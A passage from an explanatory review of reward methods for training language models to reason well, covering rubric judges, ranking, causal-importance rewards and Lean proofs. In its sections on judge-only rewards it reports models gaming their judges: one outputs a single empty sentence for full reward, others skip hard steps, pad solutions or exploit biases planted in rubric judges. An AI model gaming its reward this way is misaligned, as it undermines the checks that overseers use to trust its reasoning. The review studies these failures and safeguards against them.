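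### The same model as teacher and examiner

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions used to train the judge, and labeled the test solutions as sound or unsound. A policy trained this way might meet Gemini's standards without reasoning better.

The best independent evidence comes from the annotators' labels for 859 right answers. Each model had made four attempts at each question, so the counts are comparable:

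| Annotators' verdict | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 152 | 153 |
| Flawed share of right answers | 38% | 33% |

By the annotators' count, rubric training produced about a fifth more sound solutions but didn't reduce the number of right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Their share fell slightly, but chance could explain the drop. (The paper's breakdown by model adds up to 860 rather than 859.)

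This is compatible with the large gain in verified pass@1,024, which requires only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts. It gives less support to the claim that a typical right answer became more trustworthy. The total could also hide a shift from miracle steps to harmless slips, but the evidence for that shift depends on Gemini's judgments.

Gemini doesn't seem to have favored the rubric-trained model's style, since it agreed with the annotators on 88% of solutions from each model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from using rubrics and how much came from Gemini's knowledge of how to solve the training questions. The outcome-trained model had no help from Gemini.

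### Ranking right answers against each other

In April 2026, Jia and colleagues published a method in which the judge compares solutions instead of scoring them one at a time. The method still checks each final answer. If at least two rollouts in a group reach the right answer, the judge reads all of those solutions together and ranks them, allowing ties. Each solution's rank raises or lowers its reward by up to half a point.

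Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the judge finds one best, two tied and one worst:

| Rollout | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best right answer | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1.00 |
| Each tied right answer | 1.0 | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| Worst right answer | 0.5 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.89 | −1.00 |

The right answer with the worst reasoning is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Ranking also lets the model learn when all eight rollouts are right, a case where an outcome reward produces no update. But ranking has no effect on a lone right answer, and if every right answer in the group is flawed, the least flawed one still gets the bonus.

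Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model for questions about images whose reasoning increasingly contradicted its answers under outcome rewards. They compared ranking with two other ways of adding a judge:

| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy counting only consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Outcome plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Outcome plus a separate score for each solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
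| Outcome plus ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Ranking did best on both measures, but it was only slightly better than separate scores at preventing contradictions. Right answers with inconsistent reasoning made up 1.2% of responses with ranking and 1.5% with separate scores. Under outcome rewards alone, they made up 6.2%. Most of ranking's lead over separate scores came from getting more answers right.

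One reason may be that the judge is more consistent when it compares solutions. When the team repeated the judging four times on the same solutions, the rewards from ranking varied 37.6% less. This doesn't show that the rankings are correct, since a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent. The judge also couldn't see the images, so it couldn't detect when a solution misread one.

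### Rewarding reasoning that the model uses

A judge that checks for errors can approve a textbook derivation that the model wrote after it had settled on the answer. Yu and colleagues addressed this by adding a bonus to the outcome reward. The bonus was based on either causal importance (how much the answer depends on the reasoning) or sufficiency (whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone). To save computation, they measured causal importance at about ten points in each rollout instead of at every token.

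Each reward raised its own measure and generally the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. The researchers worried that a model could pass the sufficiency test by copying the question into its reasoning, so they built a stricter test that removes paraphrases of the question. The improvement remained under the stricter test.

They also tried a short course of imitation before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote explanations for eight kinds of puzzle on which the small model's reasoning had little influence on its answers. The small model learned to imitate the explanations, without the final answers, and then trained on outcome rewards as usual. These are approximate results at the end:

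| Explanations imitated | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended around 30% without the explanations and between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of them. Some of that gain probably came from learning how to solve the puzzles, since o3-mini's explanations contain methods that work. Still, it's encouraging that two to eight examples changed how the model reasoned for the rest of training.

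Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, and lets a reader reconstruct it, so this invalid step could earn both rewards. A model might also raise its causal importance score just by avoiding any hint of the answer until the end.

### What happens when the judge is the only reward

Adding a judge gives the model something new to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models, Skywork and one from the Qwen family, which score each step of a solution. They first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rephrasing the text barely changed them, as it should. But inserting a false assumption lowered Skywork's average score by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the question lowered Skywork's average by 0.20 and the Qwen model's by just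 0.07.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems with a judge's score as its only reward. With a small Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 4%. With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which got full reward because the judge checks for mistakes and the sentence contains none.

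To see what the Skywork judge had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

So 43% of the increase came from wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't reflect better reasoning, because the model still got almost nothing right. The scores from a larger Skywork judge had hardly changed when the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, so testing a judge on ordinary text may miss weaknesses that a policy finds during training.

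AIME problems are far too hard for a model of this size, so the experiment can't show whether a capable model would lose its ability. Gupta and Joshi describe a capable model that did when a step judge supplied the whole reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K, which is much easier than AIME, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

The exploit depends on how the judge adds up its scores. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first error, the model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the difficult ones, leaving the kind of gap they had wanted to remove. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that other models pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps.

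Rubrics don't prevent this either. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Mang and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so a longer run might have revealed more exploits. In another study, the undeserved share of newly credited rubric points rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak medical judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one.

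Using several judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### Keeping the answer check

The usual safeguard is to use the judge only alongside the answer check. An empty sentence then gets no reward, even if the judge scores it highly. With ranking, even the worst right answer gets more reward than any wrong one, so the judge can only influence which right answers training favors.

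Palandye and colleagues, who had compared process and outcome rewards in a very small model, also tried mixing the two:

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% | Not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% | 40% |

Giving the final answer a small weight in the reward was associated with much better reasoning and little loss of accuracy. But the reasoning figures come from 45 questions, and the mix with 10% process reward did worse than outcome reward alone.

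Jia and colleagues combined the answer check with a judge that scored reasoning steps, but accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with outcome rewards alone. They suspect that the policy had started producing solutions unlike those the judge was trained on. The judge reduced contradictions but did not increase the number of correct answers with consistent reasoning.

Some safeguards prevent exploitation of the judge but don't address lucky answers. Gupta and Joshi describe how VeriGate consults a step judge only when every rollout in a group has failed. This prevented the exploitation that occurred when the judge supplied the whole reward, and it lets the model learn from questions that would otherwise produce no update. But the judge never evaluates a group that contains a right answer, so it can't withhold credit from a right answer reached by luck.

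An answer check also can't stop a model from recalling an answer and writing a polished derivation for it. The more a judge responds to style, the more it will favor such a solution over an honest but clumsy one.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof replaces the judge's opinion with a strict test. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. If the model has to submit a Lean proof, the reasoning is the answer, so a proof with an invalid step gets no reward. Lean would reject the solution that assumed four roots of a polynomial were equal until the model proved that unequal roots couldn't do better. The model might still find a proof by trying things at random, but the proof would be valid. Lean wouldn't check any informal reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

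The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the intended question. For example, if a translation error produces a claim about every natural number smaller than zero, the claim is provable even if it is nonsense, because no such number exists. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 defects and loopholes, including some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

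*JURY-RL* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi describe it, uses the proof checker Lean to train a model without an answer key. The method takes the most common answer in a group, translates it into a formal claim, and tries to prove it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this worked about as well as training with the true answers (35.40 and 35.56 in one case). Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers with a proof that Lean accepted was still wrong.

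In this design, Lean checks the answer but not how each rollout reached it, so a rollout that guessed the proven answer would still earn the full reward. Formal proof prevents lucky guesses from succeeding only when the model has to write the proof itself. That approach is limited to questions that someone can state formally, which excludes most medical, legal and everyday reasoning.

### Costs and evidence compared

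Reading the reasoning takes a modest share of training time, particularly when rollouts are long. Ding and colleagues' judge wrote 3,000 to 4,000 tokens per solution, regardless of the solution's length. It took 18% of the training time for a model that wrote about 1,100 tokens per rollout and 10% for one that wrote 12,000. Re-running each rollout from many points would take more compute as the reasoning got longer.

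| Method | Extra work | What it can catch | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-error judge with a penalty | Under 20% more training time | Invalid steps, if the group also has a sound solution | The same model labeled the training data and measured the result |
| Rubric scores | A strong model writes a rubric per question, and a small judge reads every rollout | Missing justification and unexplained jumps | Human labels show more sound solutions but no fewer flawed right answers |
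| Ranking | One judge call per question | Right answers with weaker reasoning than others in the group | The test measures only whether reasoning and answer agree |
| Causal importance reward | About ten forced answers per rollout | Reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer | Small models, mostly on puzzles |
| Sufficiency reward | Two calls to another model per rollout | Vague or incomplete reasoning | Small models, mostly on puzzles |
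| Formal proof | Translating each question into Lean | Any invalid step in the submitted proof | The training result checks answers, not the model's reasoning |

The first-error penalty is the easiest to add to an existing training run and has results on the widest range of benchmarks, including programming and science. It does little for very hard questions, where the model may not produce a single sound solution to compare with a lucky one. Rubrics can help there, but only if a stronger model can already describe a good solution. Mang and colleagues dropped every training question on which Gemini's answer differed from the reference, so their method has no rubrics for questions Gemini can't solve.
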